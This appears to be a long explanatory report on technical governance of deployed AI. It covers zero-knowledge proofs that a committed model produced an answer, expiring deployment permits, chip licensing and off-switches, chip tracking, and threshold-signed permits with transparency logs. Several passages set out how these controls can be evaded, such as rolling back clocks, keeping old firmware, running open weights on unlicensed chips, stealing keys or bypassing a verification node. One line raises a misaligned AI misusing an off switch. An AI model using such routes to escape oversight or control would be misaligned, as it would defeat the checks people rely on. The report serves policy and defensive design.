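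### Proofs that don't need the weights

A zero-knowledge proof could show a customer which model answered without revealing its weights. Example Labs would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer it would then prove that

answer = F(weights, prompt, random seed)

for weights that match the commitment. F is the model's whole calculation, and the customer's computer can check the proof without repeating it.

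Random checks make this possible. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker can choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is wrong, the test almost certainly fails. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, the test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute C. Proofs for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind, designed so that the checker doesn't need A and B either.

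Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, which makes these proofs much faster than papers from 2025 suggested. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that works on the much larger Llama 4 Maverick and hides its weights. In 2025, Ong and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks with a 2024 system called zkLLM, because they multiplied the time for one proof by 2,000.

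Proving is still slow compared with running the model, and the results vary a lot between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used the DeepProve system on ordinary processors and needed almost nine minutes for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
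| Proving time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of a proof | About 135 megabytes | About 19 megabytes |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The two ratios aren't directly comparable because they use different baselines. Solberg's compares the proof with Sable's own way of running the model, while FlashProve's, reported in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), compares it with a fast commercial-style set-up. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, a customer could afford to check an occasional important answer but probably not every one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) called such systems early-stage infrastructure in June, and that still seems fair.

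The proofs also don't fully establish that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding isn't exactly repeatable. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The provider has to serve customers that version, and the authority has to test it. FlashProve by default proves only one token and doesn't check random choices, and it accepts an answer that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices, but would gradually leak secret weights, after about 20,000 proofs by Solberg's estimate.

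Song wants providers to keep their normal software and prove only a random sample of the work. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is:

(1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work is wrong and 105 pieces are checked, a cheat has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing, too small for even an enormous number of retries to help. But by default the scheme accepts an answer when just under half of the work is wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% means checking 691 pieces instead of 105, and the proof then takes 6.6 times the resources. Song, an independent researcher, has so far produced complete proofs mainly for very small models, and the argument that the faster version hides the weights is still incomplete.

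Song's first version also leaves out separate models that filter a system's answers. Such a proof could show that Example Labs ran the approved weights and system prompt even if its cyber filter was off. It also wouldn't show where the calculation took place, so a permit limited to one data centre would still need attestation.

Software mistakes can make a mathematically sound proof unreliable. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested a reworked version of zkLLM in which the proof wasn't tied to the values of the weights. Someone could change the weights and the proof would still pass, even though such proofs are mainly meant to detect changed weights.

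An authority would also have to confirm once that the published commitment belongs to the model it tested. If Sable's weights are open, anyone can recompute the commitment and compare it with the published one. If the weights are secret, the authority needs access to the model or has to trust Example Labs. The permit could then list the commitment next to the hash of the files.

None of these methods shows that a model is safe. At best they show that it is the model somebody approved.

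| Method | What it shows | Cost | Whom one must trust | Do the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A machine started approved software, and loaded approved weights if that software checks them | Suitable hardware, a verifier and a key server | The chip makers, whoever approves the software, and whoever has physical access | Yes, unless somebody breaks the hardware's protection |
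| TOPLOC | The provider ran the answer through the claimed model, but not that this model wrote it | 8 bytes per token, and one pass through the model per checked answer | The checker | No, the checker needs them |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens fit the claimed model and the agreed seed | One pass per checked answer, with hundreds to thousands of tokens | The checker | No, the checker needs them |
| *API-TAIL* | The answers are statistically consistent with the claimed model | Under 16 cents and up to eight GPU-minutes per 200 requests | The auditor | No, the auditor needs them |
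| *KBF* | A reseller's answers resemble those of the official service | Requests to both services | The developer | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the answer, or the part of it that the proof covers | 41 to 93 times the normal computation in the two fastest systems | Whoever confirmed the commitment, and the authors of the proof software | Yes with FlashProve, no with Sable |

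## Can a permission to deploy expire by itself?

The permit for Example Labs' purchasing system ends on 30 April 2027. On 1 May the company no longer has the right to run the system, but its servers will keep running it unless somebody has built a check that stops them.

An end date like this is a sunset clause, a rule that a permission lapses unless someone decides to renew it. To keep its permission, Example Labs has to apply again and show that the system still passes the tests, including tests for attacks that people have discovered in the meantime. Without an end date, an authority that doubted the system would have to gather evidence, withdraw the permission and perhaps defend its decision in court.

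Some time limits extend automatically unless someone objects. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, the European Commission has a five-year power to adopt certain detailed rules. That power continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it ends. If permits followed the same rule, an authority too busy to review a permit would renew it by default.

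When a machine enforces the expiry date, a permit lapses without anyone having to notice, and nobody can choose to overlook it. Suppose Example Labs applies for renewal in February, but a backlog keeps the authority from answering until mid-May, two weeks after the permit expires. An official would probably let the system run for those two weeks, but a server that only compares dates would shut it down. The authority therefore has to plan for such cases when it writes the permit, for example with a 30-day grace period for developers that applied on time.

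### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already sets end dates for some high-risk systems. These systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a government has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to at most four years for systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and five years for those in Annex I, which covers AI in products such as medical devices. These limits work as a sunset clause because the provider can get an extension only after a new assessment.

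The notified body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate before it expires if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time. The body has to give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

The July amendments do not change Article 44, but they postpone the requirements that a certificate confirms to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Certificates issued on those days could last until December 2031 and August 2033, which is a long time to rely on one assessment of an AI system. A major change to the system requires a new assessment, so the main risk is that attackers learn more about a system that stays the same.

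Many high-risk systems will never have a certificate that could expire. The only Annex III systems that the amended Act lists for assessment by notified bodies are biometric and emotion recognition systems. Providers of most other Annex III systems, such as software that sorts job applications, assess their own products, so they receive no certificate. The rules apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

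An expired certificate doesn't stop a system from running. Somebody has to notice the expiry and take action against the provider. Where the EU's AI Office is in charge, it can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores its orders. That is a strong incentive, but a company could still decide to pay rather than comply.

### Three places to enforce the date

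| Where the check runs | What happens after 30 April | Who could ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own software | The program refuses to load the model | The operator, by deleting the check or setting the clock back |
| A cloud provider | The provider stops the system and refuses to restart it | The provider, or a customer who moves to another provider or buys its own machines |
| The chip | The chip runs out of licensed work and halts | Anyone who can break the chip's protection, has unlicensed chips or holds the licensing key |

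A check in the operator's own software costs almost nothing and works well for a company that might forget the date. Example Labs can also stop giving hosting companies the key to its encrypted weights after 30 April, but neither measure restrains Example Labs itself.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates refusal by cloud providers as deployable now, since they can already suspend accounts or refuse to run unlicensed models. The main weakness of this approach is that customers can move to a country with looser rules. The provider also has to know which model a customer is running, which may require attestation. Each refusal loses the provider a paying customer, so an authority would probably have to make providers liable for running expired systems.

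The same survey describes enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical. It would be harder to avoid than the other two, but a chip licence in the designs below doesn't name a model. To stop Example Labs' system, the regulator would have to stop licensing the chips it runs on, which would also stop every other program on those chips.

### How a chip license would run out

Several researchers had proposed disabling AI chips that lack an up-to-date licence, an idea called offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version that could arrive as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip:

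1. The owner reads the chip's permanent device ID and sends it to the regulator, by email if necessary. The chip also has a private key, which signs reports about its firmware and used licences, but the licence refers only to the ID.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file that contains the device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
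3. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the version isn't older than a stored minimum. This stops the owner from going back to firmware without the licence check.
4. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, the device ID and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It records the number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, then adds the allowance to a meter.
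5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.
6. To renew the permission, the regulator issues another licence. To end it, the regulator does nothing.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Nobody has to send the chip a shutdown message, which is useful if the chip is in a shielded building with no internet connection.

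The permanent memory limits how many licences a chip can use, because it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits and nobody can reset them. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence uses one, the regulator can issue one licence every 18 days over five years. The chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off, so every restart uses up another licence. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends the regulator a random number at each start and waits for a signed reply. This needs no permanent record, but the owner has to reach the regulator after every restart.

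The firmware version is also open to physical attack. Petrie argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A software mistake could spread much more easily. If the manufacturer signs one faulty version of the firmware, an owner can exploit the fault indefinitely by never updating. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in 2021, when it accidentally released a driver that removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards.

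### Counting work instead of days

A chip can't easily stop on 30 April because it usually gets the time from the computer around it, and the owner can set that clock back. A trusted time server could send the chip a signed date, but the chip would then need a connection. A counter inside the chip can meter work without a connection, so it makes sense to limit the permission by work instead of time.

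Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full load, roughly the peak speed of NVIDIA's H100 on 16-bit numbers, and gets a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations:

2.6 × 10²¹ operations / 10¹⁵ operations per second = 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 30 days

At half load the same licence lasts 60 days, and at a tenth of full load it lasts 300. If the regulator issues it on 31 March, a chip at full load will stop on 30 April as intended, but one at half load will run until the end of May. Smaller licences shorten the overrun, but the owner needs many more of them. A licence for one day at full load, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, lasts two days at half load.

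Petrie's clock cycles come closer to measuring time, because a chip's clock usually keeps ticking while the chip waits for work. An owner can still switch the chip off and save unused licences for later. The regulator could make this harder by asking, before it issues new licences, for signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones.

A meter also counts harmful and ordinary work alike, so an allowance that would last a month of ordinary business could cover many harmful requests on its first day.

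### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware check gives an attacker one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition logic or data routing.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner forwards to whoever authorizes use of the chip. The authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops permitting operations, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

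An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas in computer security one success is usually enough. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret worth stealing from them.

The blocks would take up little space on a chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But the authorizer would have to sign many licences. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

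Some blocks could work without cryptography, in case quantum computers eventually break the signatures. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer and request 50 of them for each licence. After 100 licences, an attacker might know half of the secret bits and have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

Both of Petrie's designs can only turn a chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious system. A separate "guarantee processor" would check what the accelerator does against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building this into new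 accelerators, retrofitting it to existing ones, or changing only the firmware or software.

In Example Labs' case, a guarantee processor could in principle check the permit and the model's hash, then stop only the system whose permit has expired. The processor would still need a trustworthy date, and the authority would have to express the permit's terms as rules that the processor can apply.

### Tracking chips instead of stopping them

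The products companies have shipped track chips but don't disable them. NVIDIA introduced the software now called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service and now lists it as generally available. Customers install a program that reports on the condition of their chips, and attestation confirms that the chips are genuine. At the launch, NVIDIA stressed that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA could see a chip in a forbidden country but couldn't disable it.

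One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within:

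200 km per ms × 10 ms / 2 = 1,000 km

The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's key to a machine near the server. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

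In early December, the last committee chair whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of these reported provisions would make a chip stop working. The Commerce Department would also study further safeguards, which could include licensing, but the study would not itself make them mandatory.

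NVIDIA and other companies had objected through an industry group that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Later, in November, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join its own tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

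At the end of the month, NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing it.

| | Stage of development | If the owner stops cooperating |
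|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Design | The chip halts when its allowance runs out |
| Embedded off-switch | Design | The chip halts when its allowance runs out |
| Flexible guarantees | Design | It depends on the rules in the guarantee processor |
| Location check by signal delay | Demonstration | The chip keeps working, and somebody has to find it |
| Fleet Intelligence | Shipped product | The chip keeps working, and somebody has to find it |

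### Outages, stolen keys and political pressure

A hospital that uses licensed chips to read scans could lose its connection to the regulator. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. This would cover most network failures, but a longer lifetime delays a deliberate shutdown, as it does with agents' tokens.

A power cut causes more trouble for the embedded off-switch, because every block restarts at zero and the hospital needs new licences before its chips can do anything, possibly while the local network is still down. With the firmware design, the chip can load a spare licence from its own memory. Hospitals could get more spares than other owners, but those spares would then be worth stealing or misusing.

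Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can sign unlimited licences. Petrie's main defence is to require signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key isn't enough. Different batches of chips could also use different keys, which would limit the damage. In the firmware design, the manufacturer can issue an update that replaces the public key after a theft, but a thief who owns chips won't install it. In the embedded design, nobody can replace the key because it is part of the circuit.

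Losing the licensing keys would be just as serious, because every chip that depends on them would permanently stop working. The authorizer therefore needs backups in several places, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also raises the question of how to stop a hacker or a misaligned AI from using an off switch against other people's systems.

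Political misuse is harder to prevent with technology. If one government licensed chips around the world, it could pressure another country by letting its licenses lapse and blaming a backlog, without publishing a shutdown order that somebody could challenge in court. The law could require the government to give reasons and allow appeals, as Article 44 does, but a foreign hospital might lose the use of its chips long before a court ruled.

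Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open who should decide on licences, and mentions domestic regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement as options. Sharing the decision among those countries would stop one government from issuing licences alone, but could let a few of them block everyone's renewals. Countries that distrust the arrangement would have good reason to buy chips elsewhere.

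### Old chips and open weights

Security blocks can't protect chips that companies have already sold. Petrie's firmware update could reach some of them, and he suggests that owners who refuse it could lose their warranty or easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a large cloud company, but it is unlikely to persuade a smuggler, who doesn't expect a warranty.

Old chips matter less as the world's AI computing capacity grows. If capacity doubled every year and all new chips needed a licence, the old, unlicensed chips would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But new designs take years to reach the market, so this decline wouldn't start for some time.

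Open weights are a more lasting problem, because an expired permit doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. They can run those copies on old chips, on chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme or, if the model is small enough, on an ordinary computer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the open release and spread of a dangerous model could make an off switch impossible.

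Supporters of chip licensing can reply that training a leading model, or serving one to millions of people, takes far more hardware. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, and at that scale an owner would struggle to find enough unlicensed ones. But a company that needs only a few chips to run an open model could keep running it after 30 April without much trouble.

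## Who runs the verification nodes, and what if they fail?

The supplier can check the bearings order on its own machine, but other organizations hold some of the facts it needs. The company's records show whether the employee still works there, and a public register may list who can sign for the company. If a machine that stores this information is down or its operator is dishonest, the supplier's check can fail.

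Governments have the same problem when an agent applies for a permit for someone. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar where Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank described three ways for a service to check an agent's authority. The service can keep the authorization record itself, ask an authoritative source, or accept signed, portable evidence.

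| | The supplier keeps the record | The supplier asks an authoritative source | The agent brings signed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the bearings order | The company enters the agent and its limit in the supplier's portal | The supplier queries a register or the company's server | The agent sends the permission that the company signed |
| What has to be running | The supplier's system | The supplier's system and the source | The supplier's system |
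| How a cancellation takes effect | The company cancels the record at every supplier | The next query shows it | The supplier downloads a list, or the permission expires |
| Who learns of the order | The supplier | The supplier, and the source at least learns of the query | The supplier |

Keeping the record is simplest for a supplier with a few regular customers. But a company with 40 suppliers has to change 40 records when the employee leaves.

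Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure supports these checks. She rated it strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, because national ID systems can do this, partial for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak for proving that somebody may represent a company. Infrastructure for confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built". These are one specialist's ratings of government systems, but the parts supplier is in much the same position. It can find out who the employee is far more easily than whether she allowed this order.

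### Finland's register of who may act for whom

Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations is a working example of an authoritative source. According to Suomi.fi, a service can query the system to check whether one person may act for another person or an organization. The system searches the population, guardianship, trade and other registers, along with a register of mandates that people have granted, and returns a result in real time. One type of query returns a list of the matters the person may handle, and an empty list means she has no right to act.

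A parent can usually act for a child, and a managing director for a company, without a mandate. Acting for another adult normally requires a mandate, which people can grant or cancel online. Each service sets its own rules, so it can turn away a guardian whose child is in care, or anyone acting for a bankrupt company. Pharmacies use the system to check who may collect another person's prescriptions.

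In *Suomi.fi e-Authorizations*, DVV, the Finnish agency that runs the system, uses "agent" to mean a person or company that represents another. A service must have strong identification before it can connect. The system could therefore help the supplier confirm that the employee may act for her company, but its published descriptions don't cover a software agent with 500 euros to spend by Friday.

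### A check the agent can't go around

Eichholtzer's main principle was that an AI should never police itself, so systems outside the agent have to check its actions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) likewise calls for services to enforce the agent's authorization at the point where an action takes effect. For the bearings order, that is where the sales system records it.

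| Where the node sits | How an order could avoid it |
|---|---|
| In the agent's own program | A hacked or faulty program skips the check |
| At the exit from the company's network | A helper running elsewhere sends the order |
| At the supplier's public gateway | A program inside the supplier's network contacts the sales system directly |
| Directly in front of the sales system | An attacker breaks into the node or the sales system |

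The supplier can stop agents from bypassing the node by giving only the node the credential that lets a program create orders. An agent that gets into the network another way still can't buy anything. The company may also want its own node to keep a running total across suppliers, but that works only if every order has to pass through it.

### When a node stops answering

A node that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, the supplier can block every order (failing closed) or let orders through unchecked (failing open). The supplier has the same choice when it can't reach the server that renews agents' tokens or the verifier that checks a machine's attestation.

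Suppose 1,000 orders arrive during an outage, each delay costs 20 cents, and one order in 1,000 is fraudulent and costs 500 euros:

cost of blocking = 1,000 × 0.20 = 200 euros

cost of allowing = 1 × 500 = 500 euros

If each delay cost one euro instead, blocking would cost 1,000 euros and allowing would be cheaper, provided fraudsters didn't know about the outage. But an attacker who can overload the node could cause an outage and then send 20 fraudulent orders, which would cost 10,000 euros. A payment system should therefore usually block orders during an outage, since most purchases can wait and a payment may be impossible to recover.

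A hospital has to weigh a node failure differently, because blocking a request could kill a patient, for example when an agent is fetching an unconscious patient's allergies for an emergency doctor. The hospital could let the doctor override the check, but record who did it and review every case afterwards. The override should only allow reading that patient's record. If it also let the agent change a prescription or copy thousands of records, an attacker would have good reason to disable the node. Keeping a copy of the permissions inside the hospital would also let checks continue during short network failures, though the copy might miss a recent cancellation.

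Many cases fall between the two. If a pharmacy can't reach the Finnish register, a pharmacist has to decide whether to give a man's insulin to someone who says she is his daughter. Pharmacies should plan for such an outage, even though DVV describes the service as available around the clock "without disruptions".

### Three signatures out of five

If one node signs all deployment permits, no new permits can be issued if it fails, and anyone who steals its key can forge them. The authority could instead split the key among five nodes run by different organizations, so that any three can sign a permit together.

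A small example shows how this works. Let the private key be 7, and hide it in a curve:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

Node 1 gets f(1) = 12, node 2 gets f(2) = 23 and node 3 gets f(3) = 40. Nodes 4 and 5 get 63 and 92. Any three of these shares determine the curve, and its value at x = 0 is the key. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 could calculate it like this:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Two shares aren't enough, because a curve of this kind can pass through two points and still have any value at zero. Real systems use random numbers dozens of digits long and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

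In threshold signing, each node uses its share of the key to produce part of a signature, and any three parts combine into one complete signature. A data centre can check this signature with a single public key, without identifying which nodes took part. The nodes never put the key back together, and they can create their shares jointly so that nobody has the whole key even at the start.

If each node is down 1% of the time and the failures are independent, signing fails only when at least three nodes are down together:

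10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three nodes out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. The result is about one failure in 100,000 checks, compared with one in 100 for a single node. Over a year, that is about five minutes of downtime instead of three and a half days.

| Signatures required | How often signing fails | Keys a forger needs |
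|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Once in 10 billion checks | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | Once in 20 million | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | Once in 100,000 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | Once in 1,000 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | Once in 20 | 5 |

Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise, and it also stops anyone from using one approval at two warehouses, as long as each node refuses to approve the same single-use number twice. This works because any two groups of three nodes share at least one node. If two signatures were enough, nodes 1 and 2 could approve the order at one warehouse while nodes 3 and 4 approved it at the other. The protection fails if somebody has hacked the only node that both groups share. With four signatures out of five, any two groups share at least three nodes, so one hacked node would not be enough.

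### Five nodes that fail together

These figures depend on the nodes failing independently. If all five run the same software, and bad updates stop all of them 0.1% of the time, signing fails about once in 990 checks, a hundred times as often. A flaw that exposes one node's key share would probably expose the others too, so the forger would need to find only one flaw.

A shared operator causes similar problems. If one company runs three of the five nodes, its staff can sign permits without anyone else. If those three nodes go down together 1% of the time, signing fails about once in 100 checks, which is no more reliable than a single node. Using five different companies doesn't help much if they all rent machines in the same data centre.

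The organizations running the nodes also have to examine the evidence separately. If all five rely on the same forged evaluation report, they will sign a bad permit with five genuine key shares. But honest organizations that judge separately may disagree about whether a system meets the rules, and the authority then can't get three signatures even though every machine is working.

Requiring five organizations to approve a request is probably worth the trouble for a permit that lasts six months, but an order for two bearings doesn't need it.

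### Making a bad permit visible

Suppose a thief steals three key shares and signs a permit for a copy of Example Labs' purchasing system that has its cyber filter switched off. The thief shows the permit to only one data centre, where it passes the signature check. If the data centre also requires proof that the permit is in a public transparency log, the thief has to publish the permit where Example Labs and the authority can see it.

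Such a log combines hashes in pairs. With four permits, whose hashes are h1 to h4, it works like this:

```
h12   = hash(h1, h2)
h34   = hash(h3, h4)
root4 = hash(h12, h34)
```

The log's operator signs and publishes the last value, called the root. To show that permit 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12, which together are called an inclusion proof. The data centre hashes permit 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 and checks that the outcome matches the root. The proof stays small as the log grows. For a million permits, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

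A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. After four more permits, the new root is:

```
root8 = hash(root4, h5678)
```

Here h5678 combines the hashes of the four new permits. Anyone who saved the old root can ask for h5678 and repeat the calculation. If the operator has deleted or changed permit 2 in the meantime, the result won't match the new root.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing the data centre one that contains the forged permit and everybody else one that doesn't. Each log would pass its own consistency proofs, so people have to compare the roots they receive to detect this. For deployments that must withstand the compromise of one log, Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest registering records in several logs and checking that they agree.

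Somebody also has to read the entries. An inclusion proof shows that a permit is public, but not that the authority was right to issue it, and a forged permit that nobody looks at for months can do as much harm as a secret one. Example Labs can watch for permits in its own name, much as website owners watch the public logs of web certificates that browsers rely on. But if the thief invents a developer, no real company will be watching for that name. The authority would have to compare every entry with its own files, and ideally an outside group would do the same in case the authority is at fault.

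Even if people monitor the log, they can detect a bad permit only after someone has signed it. An authority could require each permit to be in the log for a week before it takes effect, which is tolerable for a six-month permit but useless for an approval that lasts 15 minutes.

### Recording what agents did

A log can also hold records of agents' actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. His agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and he ends up with a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. Without linked records, he can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, or whom to ask for a refund.

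The proposal has four kinds of record: what the user and agent said to each other, what each agent did, who delegated authority to whom, and how that authority changed over time. A shared trace number connects the records. The airline would record the booking as its own system received it, so the user needn't rely on his agent's account. An independent service would sign important records and send them to a transparency log.

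The design helps an auditor reconstruct events afterwards and isn't meant to block them. It can't help if the airline refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. Kieran Sweeney (2026), a developer building a tool for delegating credentials to agents, points out that many shops recognise a customer only by a session cookie and don't use OAuth, so the audit format has to work without it. That seems right for consumer agents, though a format that works without OAuth would also suit his own product.

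### What a node learns about people

A node that checks permissions can collect a lot of information. In the Finnish pharmacy check, an employee enters personal identity codes to find out whether one person may act for another. If a central service kept all such queries, its operator could see who collects whose medicine, and when. A node that checked purchases for thousands of shops could build a shopping history of everyone who uses an agent.

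An offline credential prevents this, because the service can check it without contacting the issuer. Eichholtzer compares such a credential to a sealed letter of authority, and Biometric Update reports that the EU is testing such credentials under its Digital Identity framework. To check for cancellations, a supplier can download a list with one bit for every permission. A list of a million permissions takes 125 kilobytes, and downloading all of it doesn't reveal which one the supplier wants to check. But the supplier still sees every field in the credential, including those it doesn't need.

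Selective disclosure fixes that. The company combines each field with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals only the fields the supplier needs, along with their random numbers, so the supplier can check the 500-euro limit without seeing the employee's name. The random numbers for the hidden fields stay secret, which stops the supplier from guessing those fields by hashing every likely value. However, the company's signature is the same every time, so two suppliers who compare records can tell they dealt with the same agent. The company can prevent this by issuing a batch of copies and having the agent use each one once.

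A zero-knowledge proof can reveal even less. The agent could prove that it has a validly signed permission, that the limit is at least 360 euros and that the deadline hasn't passed, without showing the permission itself. With a suitable design, nobody can link one proof to the next. But then the supplier can't add up the agent's orders, so the agent could spend 360 euros twice on a 500-euro budget. The proof therefore has to include something that exposes repeated use, which complicates the system.

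| | What the issuer learns when the agent uses it | What the supplier learns | Can suppliers link the agent's visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live query | That this supplier is checking this permission | Whatever the answer contains | Yes, if the identifier stays the same |
| Offline credential | Nothing | Every field | Yes |
| Selective disclosure | Nothing | The fields the agent reveals | Yes, unless the agent uses a new copy each time |
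| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing | That certain conditions are met | No, unless something else identifies the agent |

Selective disclosure is enough for buying the bearings, because the supplier has to know who will pay and where to send them. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when a service only needs to know that someone is entitled to use it.

Audit records can undo some of this protection. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a trace number can reveal the size of a task and, with the delegation chain, who took part in it. They suggest putting only hashes of conversations in public logs and using different identifiers for different services. Even then, an entry reveals that an interaction took place and when.

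### Who is building this infrastructure

China has published the most detailed national scheme. On 26 June 2026, its standards administration announced seven documents on connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique identity code and issue its credentials. They can also suspend or revoke its identity. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

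The documents are guidance for now. The administration plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Standards for auditing agents are also planned, but it's unclear whether those will be mandatory. Central registration would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent. It would also let the registration providers cut an agent off everywhere, and their failures would affect many services at once.

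The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) reports that an advisory board agreed on 17 June to go ahead with "AI ID codes". Estonia has not yet built the system. A person could allow an agent only to view data, for example, or to make payments up to a set limit. Prime Minister Kristen Michal hopes Estonia will be the first country with official identities for agents, though China announced its documents nine days later.

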